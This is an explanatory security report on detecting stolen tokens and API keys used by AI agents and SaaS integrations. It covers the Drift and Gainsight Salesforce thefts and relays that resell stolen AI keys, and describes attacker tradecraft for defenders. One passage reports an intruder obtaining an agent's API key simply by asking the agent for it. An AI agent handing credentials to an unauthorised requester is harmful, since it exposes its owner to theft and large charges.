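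The Sysdig burst shows the weakness of requiring several signals at once. Its eleven addresses all belonged to one network owner. On its own, the burst would score at most medium under Elastic's rule and trigger no alert. The score would rise to high only if the key's owner or the thief also used the key through another network and in another city during the same half-hour. The rule therefore gives the least protection to keys that their owners rarely use.

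Impossible-travel detection looks for two uses of a credential that are too far apart, given the time between them, for one person to have made both. detection.fyi's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* describes a rule for Microsoft accounts that requires a distance of at least 500 km, a gap of at most 90 minutes and an implied speed of at least 800 km/h. If an agent's traffic leaves through Frankfurt at 10:00 and through Virginia, about 6,500 km away, at 10:30, the implied speed is 13,000 km/h, although nobody has stolen anything. To avoid such false alarms, the rule covers only sign-ins in which a person takes part. It therefore ignores automatic token renewals, including those a thief makes with a stolen refresh token.

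Microsoft says impossible travel alerts are noisy on their own. It cut false positives by almost 75% by leaving out failed logins, ignoring known VPNs and making other changes. A related Microsoft detection, atypical travel, also ignores locations that colleagues regularly use. It first learns a new user's habits for 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes sooner.

The name of the client program is easy to fake, because the sender writes it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who collected credentials from decoy servers. In each run, the thief used between 43 and 473 false client names, including those of well-known AI crawlers, to make the requests look like they came from different visitors. A thief who knows which library an agent uses can copy that library's name too. The expected name is therefore very weak evidence that the agent sent a request,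 though an unexpected name is still worth investigating.

A connection fingerprint is harder to fake than the name a client reports. When a program opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods and options it supports, which depend on the software. The fingerprint is a hash of this list, and it identifies the kind of client. But a thief who uses the same library as the agent may get the same fingerprint. A routine software update can also change the owner's fingerprint, and a company proxy that decrypts traffic for inspection replaces every client's fingerprint with its own. Many access logs don't record fingerprints at all.

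The last signal is what the token's holder does. Bengtson told Duo that a thief often starts with GetCallerIdentity, a request that returns the identity the credentials belong to, which the legitimate owner would usually know already. GetCallerIdentity was also the first AWS request in the Sysdig case. GuardDuty flags unusual attempts to read stored secrets, taking into account the user, the location and the type of request. The speed of requests can also help. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that made 56 AWS requests in 141 milliseconds. That is too fast for a person typing, but a legitimate program can also reach such speeds by sending requests in parallel.

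Refused requests should trigger an alert even if the refusals seem to have worked. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) describes attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to reach production secrets even though AWS had blocked other requests.

### Why agents are harder to place

Most of these signals depend on a user having stable habits. Microsoft's detection of unfamiliar sign-ins needs at least five days to learn a new user's habits, while an agent's container may exist for only ten minutes. The defender therefore has to tie each agent's history to its lasting identity and expect its machine name to keep changing.

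IP addresses don't reliably show whether a token has been stolen. Many containers may share one public address, so if one steals another's token, its requests still come from the usual address. A hosting company may also send a single agent's requests through changing addresses. Elastic lists cloud functions with changing addresses as a known cause of false alarms. Microsoft says that agents obtain tokens without the device, location and multifactor signals it uses to assess human users.

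Microsoft instead watches for agents that sign in unusually often, access resources they don't normally use, or try to access resources they have no permission for. These checks all run after the event, and they depend on the agent having a routine. The support agent routinely changes addresses, so an export of the customer table would be unusual. A research agent that chooses new sources for every task has much less of a routine, so a thief's requests could go unnoticed among its own.

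A company can give each agent its own token and send that agent's traffic through a network exit that no unrelated program shares. The company then has a short list of expected addresses for each agent, much as Netflix had for each server. Tokens bound to a cryptographic key, which a later section covers, reduce the dependence on addresses.

### Two thousand false alarms per theft

Even an accurate signal produces mostly false alarms when thefts are rare. Suppose a hypothetical company has 20,000 agent sessions a day and one token theft every 100 days. If its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions, it raises about 20 false alarms a day, or 2,000 for every theft.

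```
Sessions in 100 days:      20,000 × 100       = 2,000,000
False alarms per theft:    2,000,000 × 0.001  = 2,000
After a second signal:     2,000 × 0.01       = 20
```

If the detector catches the theft, one alarm in 2,001 is real. The company gets 20 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, its analysts spend 333 hours on false alarms for every theft, and after months of this they may well dismiss the real one. To get down to one false alarm per theft, the detector would have to flag only one legitimate session in two million.

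Now the company adds a second signal that filters out 99% of the false alarms. About 20 false alarms remain for each theft, or one every five days, and checking all 20 takes a little over three hours. One alarm in 21 is real, or nearly 5%. That share is still low, but there are few enough alarms for an analyst to investigate each one properly.

The calculation works only if the two signals have different innocent causes. When an employee switches on a VPN, the address, the city and often the network owner change together. If the first signal is a new address and the second is a new city, the second might let through half of the false alarms instead of 1%, leaving 1,000. An unusual request, such as an export of the customer table, is a better second signal to pair with a new address, because switching on a VPN doesn't cause it.

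Requiring a second signal also causes the company to miss some thefts. If the first signal catches 90% of thefts and the second confirms 80% of those, the company catches 72% and misses 28%. It should therefore store the alarms that fail the second test, even if it doesn't alert anyone to them, so that an analyst can search them later. It can also require less evidence before raising an alert about its most powerful tokens.

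AWS GuardDuty applies the same principle by combining findings from different sources. In November 2025, it combined several signs of stolen credentials into one critical alert, according to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign*. The thieves were mining cryptocurrency on other companies' servers and containers.

### Tracing everything the token did

After an alert, the defender first has to find out whether the credential's use was legitimate. For an agent, that means asking its owner about new network exits or deployments and looking for the request in the agent's log. Microsoft's guide to token theft advises assuming a breach if nobody can confirm the activity was valid.

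If the token came from Microsoft, the investigator can use its token identifier and session identifier. Their names differ from log to log, as Microsoft's documentation shows:

| Log | Sign-in session | Single access token |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | Session ID | Unique Token Identifier |
| Requests to Microsoft Graph | SessionId | SignInActivityId |
| Mail (Exchange) | AADSessionId | UniqueTokenId |
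| Files (SharePoint) and chat (Teams) | AADSessionId | UniqueTokenId |

Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs, including many agents, read and change data in Microsoft's services. The investigator copies the token identifier from the suspicious sign-in and searches the Graph log for it:

```
MicrosoftGraphActivityLogs
| where SignInActivityId == "<token identifier>"
| project TimeGenerated, IPAddress, RequestMethod, RequestUri
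| order by TimeGenerated asc
```

This search lists every logged Graph request made with that token, in order. It works only if the company had already set up storage for the Graph log. Searching the mail, file and chat logs for the same identifier then shows the actions taken there with the token.

Next, he searches for the session identifier, because the thief may have used a refresh token to get more access tokens. This search also returns the owner's activity, since both sets of tokens come from the same sign-in. He can separate the thief's requests from the owner's by address, client program and time, and by removing every request that appears in the agent's log. Some alerts, including those for unusual tokens, may have no matching entry in the sign-in log, so Microsoft advises checking the other logs too.

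In a case that Microsoft studied, an attacker intercepted a user's credentials, started his own session and used Graph to create applications that would preserve his access. The new session had its own identifier, so a search for the victim's earlier session would have missed it. The applications could also keep working after the company revoked the user's tokens. The investigator therefore has to find anything the attacker created, such as new applications, devices, sign-in methods and mail-forwarding rules, and remove it before restoring the account.

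The company also has to decide when to cut the thief off. Microsoft's guide says that learning about the attacker is sometimes more important than responding at once, and that replacing an application's credentials immediately may not be the best first step. Waiting might make sense if the thief is only looking around, but if he is exporting customers' data, the harm outweighs the value of the extra information. On AWS, the company may also have to shut down the compromised server, because an attacker who still controls it can fetch the next set of credentials.

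CloudTrail has a similar pair of identifiers. The access key identifier changes when AWS renews a server's credentials, while the session name contains the server's identifier and stays the same. An investigator can search for the access key identifier to follow one stolen set of credentials, or for the session name to follow every set issued to that server. Neither search covers other credentials that the thief obtained along the way, so the investigator also needs to replace each password or key that could be read with the token and search for its use separately. In the Sysdig case, a search for the stolen AWS key would end at the requests for the SSH key. The theft of the database would appear only in the logs of the gateway server and the database.

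## Salesloft Drift, August 2025: a chat agent's tokens used against its customers

Many companies also give another company's agent access to their accounts, and they cannot read that agent's own log. Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on its customers' websites. Its owner, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams. Customers could connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support tickets. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token that let it act in the customer's account.

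In August 2025, intruders used stolen copies of these tokens to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruders took the tokens from Salesloft's servers, so they did not have to trick the chatbot.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

The known intrusion began on 22 March 2025, more than four months before any customer lost data. Notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarise the security firm Mandiant's findings. Between March and June, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code. They downloaded code, copied secrets from environment variables, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens. The intruders may have used the stolen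 secrets to get into AWS, but the notices don't confirm this or explain how the intruders first got into GitHub.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, places the thefts from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. The intruders copied support cases, accounts, user lists and sales opportunities, then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

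Salesloft first said, wrongly, that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, which records its coding agents' tool calls, found that its Salesforce account was untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email. Nobody had notified Elastic; it investigated because it knew it used Drift. A list of the vendors that hold a company's tokens is therefore worth keeping.

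Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it.

### A familiar application at an unfamiliar address

In its log, Salesforce attributes Drift's requests to the Drift application and the user account it connects through. It attributes a thief's requests the same way if the thief uses Drift's token. The table shows which parts of a log entry could have revealed the thief.

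| Part of the entry | What the thief's requests showed | Unusual for Drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Valid, issued to Drift | No |
| Application and user | Drift and its usual account | No |
| Address | One at Amazon, one at the hosting company DigitalOcean, or one of 18 exits from Tor, a network that hides the sender's address | Yes |
| Client program | Names such as Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0 and python-requests/2.32.4 | Yes, if Drift's usual name is known |
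| Queries | Counts of whole tables, then large exports | Very probably |

The client name "Multi-Org-Fetcher" suggests a tool for collecting data from many Salesforce customers, while python-requests is a common programming library that a company's own scripts may use. Of the two, Larsen and colleagues label only "Multi-Org-Fetcher" malicious. The queries are more informative than the client names. A chat agent might look up the person it is talking to, but it has little reason to run `SELECT COUNT() FROM Case`, which returns the total number of support cases.

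Detection systems that monitor sign-ins did not help much. Microsoft (2026) explains that the intruders used applications and identities the customers had already approved, so the thefts produced none of the usual sign-in anomalies.

The customers also couldn't subtract the agent's log from the service's log, as the support company did with its customer database, because Salesloft held Drift's log. A list of Drift's addresses was a partial substitute. Clari/Salesloft told companies whose services connect to Drift that all its traffic should come from a published set of addresses, and that they should treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. If S is the set of requests made with Drift's token and P is the set of published addresses, the requests to investigate are:

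```
{r in S : address(r) not in P}
```

This test fails if the thief sends requests through Drift's servers. The intruders had access to Drift's AWS environment, so they might have been able to do that, but the published evidence shows them using outside addresses.

### Five days in Cloudflare's log

The most detailed account from a victim is that of Cloudflare (2025), the network company whose Workers service appeared in the Sysdig case. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it and Salesforce to manage support cases. Its investigators reconstructed these events, with times in UTC:

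| Time in August | What the intruders did | Address |
|---|---|---|
| 9th, 11:51 | Tested a Cloudflare customer's API token, which was invalid | Amazon |
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in to Salesforce and listed the types of record there | Amazon |
| 13th, 19:33 | Read the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them | Amazon |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how the support team works, and checked the limits on requests | Amazon |
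| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases | Amazon |
| 17th, 11:11:23 | Logged in again | DigitalOcean |
| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the support cases | DigitalOcean |
| 17th, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job | DigitalOcean |

An alert for any IP address outside Drift's published list would have fired at the first login, about 21 hours before the first query on the cases and four and a half days before the main export. The attack was much slower than in the Sysdig case, so even a delayed log would have left plenty of time to disconnect Drift.

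A looser rule that flagged only a new network owner might have missed the intruders until they moved to DigitalOcean, 33 seconds before the export began. Drift ran on AWS, so its legitimate requests probably came from Amazon addresses, as the intruders' earlier requests did. A limit on the number of requests would also have been a weak defense, since Cloudflare believes the intruders checked the limits to stay below them.

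Cloudflare began its response on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. On 20 August, Salesloft had published a notice about revoking the tokens, but Cloudflare had no indication then that the notice concerned its own data.

The stolen token belonged to a chatbot for website visitors, which does not seem to need access to every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the permissions it needs and never to connect one through an administrator's account.

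### What the deletion removed

Salesforce lets a program export large amounts of data by submitting a query as a job, which runs in the background and produces a file the program can download. The job stays visible in the account for a limited time, unless somebody deletes it sooner. The intruders deleted their job, which removed what Cloudflare calls the primary evidence. But Salesforce's event logs are separate from the jobs they describe, and Cloudflare used them to reconstruct the export, including the time of the deletion. Larsen and colleagues also found that deleting jobs had left the logs intact.

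These logs recorded which queries ran, when, and from which address. From these and other records, Cloudflare concluded that the intruders had taken the text of the cases and customers' contact details, but no attachments. The logs could not show what the intruders did with the text afterwards, and Cloudflare couldn't establish where the invalid token of 9 August came from.

How much other customers could reconstruct depended on which logs they had. Google's report recommends three checks:

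1. Event Monitoring logs, for unusual activity by Drift's user account.
2. Authentication records for the Drift application.
3. UniqueQuery events, which record the text of the queries.

It also advises customers to ask Salesforce support for the intruders' exact queries, the only option for a company without the third log. Event Monitoring is part of Salesforce Shield, an add-on to the main product, so customers faced much the same problem as most victims of the 2023 Microsoft intrusion.

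Even with the add-on, analysts may have to combine entries. According to a note in one of Microsoft's published searches, one type of Salesforce event lacks the connected application's name, so the analyst has to match the application's identifier to an entry that has both. Microsoft's search tool also covers at most 30 days of raw events. That would have been enough for Cloudflare, which heard of the theft 11 days after the first login, but with a slower notification, the first requests could have been too old to search.

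### 104 more tokens in support tickets

Customers often paste logs and settings into support tickets, sometimes including a working password or key. Anyone who steals the tickets also gets these credentials, most of which open accounts at other companies. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign.

Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases with programs that look for the format of its own tokens and for strings too random to be ordinary text. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all between about 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the main export. It saw no suspicious activity with any of them. It could not replace AWS keys or database passwords in the same tickets because it had not issued them, so it had to ask its customers to act. It told them to treat everything they had ever shared through the support system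 as compromised.

Each secret found this way needs its own investigation. Suppose a customer of the support company in the earlier example pasted an AWS key into a ticket in March, and a thief copied the ticket on 17 August. The customer has to revoke the key, then search CloudTrail for its identifier from 17 August onwards. A search that starts when the company learned of the theft would miss the days before that, when the danger was greatest.

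The intruders' searches may show what they were looking for, but only if the searches were run inside Salesforce. Clari/Salesloft lists one such query, which searched a field of the support cases for known patterns of secrets. According to Google's report, the intruders also searched the data after taking it, and no victim has a log of those searches. A company therefore has to assume that the intruders found every secret in the stolen text.

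Revoked tokens are still worth watching, because an attempt to use one shows that somebody is working through the stolen data. Cloudflare's log recorded a similar attempt on 9 August, when the intruders tested the invalid token. The request carried the name of TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets and checks whether they work. Cloudflare thinks the token may have come from another Drift customer's data. One failed test does not justify an alarm, but the same IP address appeared in Cloudflare's Salesforce log three days later, and a search across both logs would have connected them.

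Thieves usually have many credentials to test, which makes them easier to notice. A defender can count how many tokens each address tries, as well as how many addresses use each token. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary*, from a later case, includes a new alert for TruffleHog testing AWS keys in bulk.

### The request that Okta refused

The intruders also tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, the identity company. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempts failed because they came from an address that Okta had not permitted. Such a restriction requires work from three parties:

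1. The vendor of the connected application publishes the addresses from which its servers send requests.
2. The customer enters those addresses in the platform's settings for that application.
3. The platform checks the sender's address as well as the token, and refuses any request from elsewhere.

When a customer restricts a token to the vendor's IP addresses, a thief who copies it can use it only by sending requests from one of those addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift had published its addresses before the attack and that Salesforce supported the restriction. Customers could therefore have blocked these particular thefts.

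Setting up the restriction took Okta considerable effort because it covered employees as well as programs. Employees had to connect through a company VPN with private exit addresses, or Salesforce would refuse them. Restricting only connected applications takes less work.

Many integrations can't use a list of allowed addresses. Okta wants this control on every online service it uses, but says that many providers don't offer it. Some vendors have no stable addresses to publish because their programs run on short-lived cloud servers. If such a vendor published its cloud provider's whole address range, the list would also admit a thief who rented a server from that provider. A program on an employee's phone or laptop changes address whenever the employee travels. Cequence (2025), a security vendor, recommends keeping lists where possible and otherwise judging an address by its network, location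 and history.

Okta found the refused attempts when it searched its logs after learning of the theft at Salesloft, but it could have found them sooner with an automatic alert. When a platform refuses a valid token because of where the request came from, either the token was probably stolen or the vendor moved its servers without telling anyone. The platform's customer can usually find out which by asking the vendor. If the attempt on Okta had come early in the campaign, asking Salesloft might also have led to a warning for its other customers.

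### Gainsight: the same signs, much older tokens

Three months later, Salesforce customers lost data through another connected application. Gainsight sells software for managing customer relationships, and its connector held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight about requests that used these tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's applications or addresses, and revoked all the connector's tokens the same day.

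The Gainsight activity looked like the Drift theft in a customer's log. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told its members to look for bulk exports by the Gainsight user account, addresses from Tor and commercial VPNs, and three client names that investigators had also seen in the Drift campaign, including Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again reported that its controls had protected it.

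The origin of the tokens is less clear. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that a member of the group ShinyHunters claimed secrets from the Drift theft had let them into Gainsight. Okta's account, published a week after the discovery, also describes a recent break-in at Gainsight.

Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, written after the investigation, gives evidence against this. On 20 November, people claiming to be the intruders sent Mandiant a file of 285 Gainsight tokens, dating from October 2017 to August 2023. Only about 66 of them (23%) still existed in Gainsight's systems. A thief who broke in during autumn 2025 would presumably have taken current tokens, so the file was probably copied around August 2023, two years before the Drift theft.

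Gainsight benefits from this conclusion, but Mandiant and the security firm CrowdStrike had full access to its systems, and the tokens' dates are hard to explain otherwise. A secret from the Drift theft may still have led the intruders to an old copy of the tokens stored elsewhere, but nobody has published evidence of that. Gainsight's logs went back only one year, so they couldn't show who took the tokens in 2023 or whether the tokens came from Gainsight.

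The use of the tokens left a better record. On 22 October, the intruders tested about 250 tokens to see which still worked. Between 16 and 19 November, they used the working ones to take data. An alert on the bulk test would have given Salesforce more than three weeks' warning.

### What Salesforce now requires

Gainsight blames the theft on tokens that never expired. It now replaces its Salesforce tokens every few hours, and Gainsight says that renewal works only from addresses it trusts. Salesforce has since imposed similar rules on its partners. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires four controls for any partner application that more than two customers use in production:

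| Control | How it works | Effect on a stolen token |
|---|---|---|
| Proof key for code exchange (PKCE) | Ties a one-time sign-in code to the program that requested it | None, since it protects an earlier step |
| Rotation | Each refresh token works once, and Salesforce then issues a new one | A copy stops working when the owner next renews |
| Idle limit | A refresh token expires after 30 days without use | Ends forgotten tokens, but not those in regular use |
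| Address list | Salesforce accepts refresh tokens only from up to 256 listed addresses | A thief elsewhere cannot renew his access |

Rotation can also expose a theft. If the thief renews the token first, the owner's next attempt fails because that token has already been used. Gupta (2026), in *Salesforce ECA Security Compliance for AppExchange ISVs*, explains that Salesforce then cancels every token issued under the same authorisation, including the thief's. But a program that sends two renewal requests at once can cause the same failure, so a failed renewal isn't proof of theft.

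The address list covers less than the restriction that protected Okta, because it applies only when a program renews its access. A thief with a current access token can use it from anywhere until it expires, unless the customer has also restricted ordinary requests. The list would still have made the Drift theft much harder, since the intruders returned to Cloudflare's account over five days and probably had to renew their access.

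The address requirement doesn't cover some applications, including those that run on a user's own device. Gupta adds that it also doesn't affect programs that sign each request for an access token with a private key, because they have no refresh token. For those programs, the defender has to protect the key and restrict addresses in another way.

The original deadline was 11 May 2026, but Lightico (2026), one of the partners, told its customers that Salesforce would enforce the rules on 25 June. Docusign (2026) was still introducing them in early August. Meanwhile, a similar breach occurred at Klue, a market-intelligence company. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* says that Klue detected the breach on 12 June and that the intruders reached customer data in Salesforce, HubSpot and other services. Salesforce (2026) says it disabled Klue's application on 17 June.

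Customers can now detect this kind of theft without keeping their own list of a vendor's IP addresses. After studying the Drift, Gainsight and Klue cases, Microsoft added an alert to its security software for when a connected Salesforce application becomes active at a new IP address. Microsoft also worked with Salesforce to add the application's identity and permissions to the data its analysts see. Faster detection still requires Salesforce Shield.

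## Stolen keys to AI services and their resale in 2026

A harness needs tokens for its tools and an API key to call the model. A thief who copies the API key can run the model at the owner's expense or sell access to it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "token jacking" and described the trade in 2026.

Model providers charge for each word fragment, also called a token, and newer, more complex models cost more. Many providers set no limit on use because a sudden cut-off would interrupt customers' work. They bill periodically, so the owner of a stolen key may first learn of the theft from the bill.

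### How a relay sells access

Sellers on marketplaces such as Taobao offer several companies' models at a steep discount. Okta's researchers have studied this market too, and Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, puts some discounts at 70% to 90%. The seller runs a relay, a server between the buyer and the provider, which works like this:

1. The buyer pays and receives a key that works only at the relay.
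2. The buyer's program sends a prompt to the relay with that key.
3. The relay replaces the buyer's key with a provider's key from its pool and forwards the prompt.
4. The provider returns the answer to the relay and charges the owner of the pooled key.

Many relays run on free programs such as new-api, which rotate the pooled keys and keep each buyer's account.

Unit 42 writes that relays can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. In cases it handled, thieves used exposed credentials in a relay within minutes, and charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. Wes (2026), in *[FORECAST] Stolen AI Tokens Are Becoming the New Cloud Skeleton Key* points out that the account names no victim, provider, type of key or date. This makes it hard to say how typical the loss was. Okta also mentions a bill of nearly a million dollars,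 which may well be from the same case.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, gives a better documented example. In March 2026, a bug disabled the sign-in page of a researcher's agent dashboard, leaving the dashboard open to the internet. An intruder got the agent's API key by asking the agent for it, then used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

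Relays don't depend entirely on theft. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a relay with 872 active users that charges 5% to 15% of the official price. Its operators say its pool consists of accounts with promotional credits from cloud providers. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* mentions Poison Claude alongside sellers of stolen logins, but Okta's evidence suggests that it runs on free credits. When a relay uses such credits, no customer receives a strange bill, so only the provider can notice the abuse.

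### What thieves had in stock

Many stolen credentials come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins and cookies from a computer. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses one collection, which somebody released for free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. These are four of the ten providers whose session tokens Okta counted:

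| Provider | Different tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but this is true only because a Google token gives access to all of Google's services, including its AI. Anthropic's tokens are a better measure of interest in AI, and 7% of the machines held them. A separate search found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them OpenAI's. An unexpired token may still fail if its owner has signed out.

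The collection contained only 24 working API keys for AI services. A relay can use such keys directly, while a session token gives access to a person's account and whatever they have stored there.

### One key, many strangers

Suppose the support agent's model key ends up in a relay's pool, and two hundred strangers use it for coding, translation and homework. The provider's log attributes all of this to one key, and perhaps to one address and one client program. Even if the strangers live on four continents, an impossible-travel rule can check only the relay's location. Only the relay's records could distinguish the buyers, and the defender doesn't have those records. If a buyer uses the model for an attack, investigators may reach the key's owner first, and Kirk adds that they will have much more trouble tracing the attack to the buyer.

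Switching between stolen keys also hides the volume of calls. If a relay spreads 20 million calls a day over 2,000 keys, each key carries 10,000, which a company with many busy agents might overlook. The provider, unlike any single customer, can see keys from 2,000 unrelated customers being used from one address. A legitimate gateway that forwards its customers' own keys produces the same pattern, so the provider has to know which gateways to expect.

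A relay may also use more than one address. Unit 42 lists twelve addresses that sent malicious calls. It also lists a client name, Go-http-client/2.0, that many ordinary programs send too.

The customer and the provider can each see different signs of a stolen key:

| Sign | Can the customer see it? | Can the provider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| New address or client program | Only if the provider shares these details | Yes |
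| Jump in volume | Yes, though perhaps late | Yes |
| Model the owner never uses | Yes, if the usage figures list models | Yes |
| Use around the clock | Yes, if the figures are hourly | Yes |
| Prompts unrelated to the owner's work | No, because they bypass the owner's harness | Yes, if it may examine prompts |
| Many owners' keys from one address | No | Yes |

Round-the-clock use is a good sign of theft for a key that belongs to one programmer, but a weak one for an agent that answers customers at night. A call to an unfamiliar model is stronger evidence. The support agent always calls the model named in its settings, so even a single call to another one needs an explanation, even if it costs a fraction of a cent. Prompts could be the clearest evidence, but the provider doesn't know what work the owner does, and some customers' contracts forbid it to keep prompts.

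The customer can also compare totals, even if the provider doesn't list individual requests. The harness knows how many word fragments it sent and received, and the provider reports how many it charged for:

```
Provider's count for the key:    4,600,000
Harness's count:                 4,000,000
Unexplained:                       600,000
```

In this invented example, an alarm set at twice the normal volume would not go off, even though someone else may account for 13% of the use. Part of the difference could have a harmless cause, such as the harness abandoning a request that the provider then completed. As with comparing logs, this check works only if the key belongs to this agent alone.

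### Limits, address lists and usage logs

Okta reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers cap a key's use, but let them restrict the key to a list of permitted IP addresses only in some cases. Such a list would block requests sent through a relay. A company that reaches models through Amazon's Bedrock service can also look up senders' IP addresses in CloudTrail. Before relying on a cap, an owner should check whether it covers that key, whether it refuses requests or only sends a warning, and how long usage figures take to update.

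According to *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026), thieves used a small company's Google key to run up $82,314 in charges on 11 and 12 February, mostly on two Gemini models. The company normally spent $180 a month. If the thieves' spending was even over 48 hours, it came to about $1,715 an hour. A $500 cap that took effect at once would have stopped them in under 18 minutes, while a warning six hours after the spending began would have come after more than $10,000 in charges. When the company asked for help, a Google representative reportedly replied that customers are responsible for securing their own tools.

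METR had no such protection, because at the time nobody could set a spending limit on keys like the stolen one. The credits were free, so there was no bill to question either. METR often runs very large tests and was used to odd errors and refused requests, and its internal dashboard didn't show the refused requests to all users. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and monitoring for unusual key use. It also worked to remove alerts that were only noise, because its staff had in effect learned to ignore the signs of a theft.

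A thief with an administrator's account can remove these protections. Unit 42 reports that attackers use stolen developer accounts to create new keys, lift billing limits, and disable usage alerts and logging. A company should therefore send a record of every such change to a system that the account cannot control, and raise an alarm whenever someone removes a limit. It should also let only a few people remove limits. Even if the cap stays in place, a thief who uses up the allowance also stops the owner's agents.

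Okta says some providers also act on their own evidence, logging out affected users automatically and deleting their stored payment cards to limit the damage.

### React2Keys: who paid for the AI?

A campaign in November 2026 stole AI keys on a large scale. CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, published on 30 November, describes an automated operation that took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims, which press reports describe as servers, across more than 400 organisations. The attacker exploited React2Shell, a year-old flaw in widely used website software, on servers whose owners had not installed the fix. *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) dates the campaign to 9–19 November and reports that the stolen credentials included keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini, but also database passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency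 keys.

The campaign itself relied on AI. Fadilpašić's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (2026) stated under its headline on 1 December that the victims had paid for "most of it", but the research supports a weaker claim. CloudSEK says that the attacker used stolen resources to carry out further attacks. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), a summary of the research, gives two examples. The attacker used stolen Claude Code logins to run AI requests, which Anthropic charged to the victims' subscriptions, and did part of his scanning for new targets in a stolen AWS account.

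Faisal describes the AI requests as tests of stolen credentials, which would mean they cost little. None of these sources gives the total cost of the campaign's AI use or the victims' share of it. The evidence shows that some requests were billed to victims' AI accounts, but not that most were.

The attacker ranked the stolen secrets by estimated value and then tested whether they worked, trying AI keys at about ten providers. Such a test might give the owner an early sign of theft, a single request from an unfamiliar address in the usage log, though it would be far too small to set off a spending alarm. There may be another early sign on Amazon's cloud. If a stolen account had no permission to use Anthropic's models, a script applied for it in the victim's name. IntelFusions therefore advises companies to search CloudTrail for changes in model access as well as for new users.

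ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) recommends looking for jumps in AI and cloud bills since 9 November. A normal bill doesn't prove that a key is safe, because the attacker was stockpiling valuable credentials, according to Arghire's *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (2026). Installing the fix for React2Shell doesn't cancel stolen keys, so the owner has to replace every secret the server could read.

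### Whether a spending alarm is enough

A spending alarm can detect resale because a reseller makes money only by running a lot of requests, which add to somebody's bill. The alarm needs no list of addresses or knowledge of the agent's habits, and it doesn't go off when an employee switches on a VPN. Some companies may therefore feel that it makes the other checks unnecessary. For the small company with the Google key, it would have been the most useful single control, provided the alarm arrived quickly.

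But a thief may want the data an owner has already stored. A stolen session token for an AI chat service can open months of a person's conversations and uploaded files, and reading them adds nothing to the bill because the model processes no text. People paste contracts, source code and passwords into these conversations, much as Cloudflare's customers pasted tokens into support tickets, so one unnoticed visit could cost a company more than a month of resold access. In Okta's collection, session tokens were far more common than API keys.

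In May 2026, attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models probed METR's public systems, including a page for viewing agents' stored transcripts. A bug in that page could have exposed unpublished test data, some of it from sensitive models. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. If the attackers had copied the transcripts, METR would not have received any charges from model providers as a result.

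To detect a thief who is reading stored data, the defender needs a record of each conversation opened, file downloaded and export started, with the session and its origin. These events occur on the provider's service, so the customer depends on the provider to log and share them. The origin may not reveal the theft. Okta describes browsers made for replaying stolen sessions through proxies, which can make the thief appear to be in the victim's own city. Restricting access to a list of company IP addresses would still block the thief.

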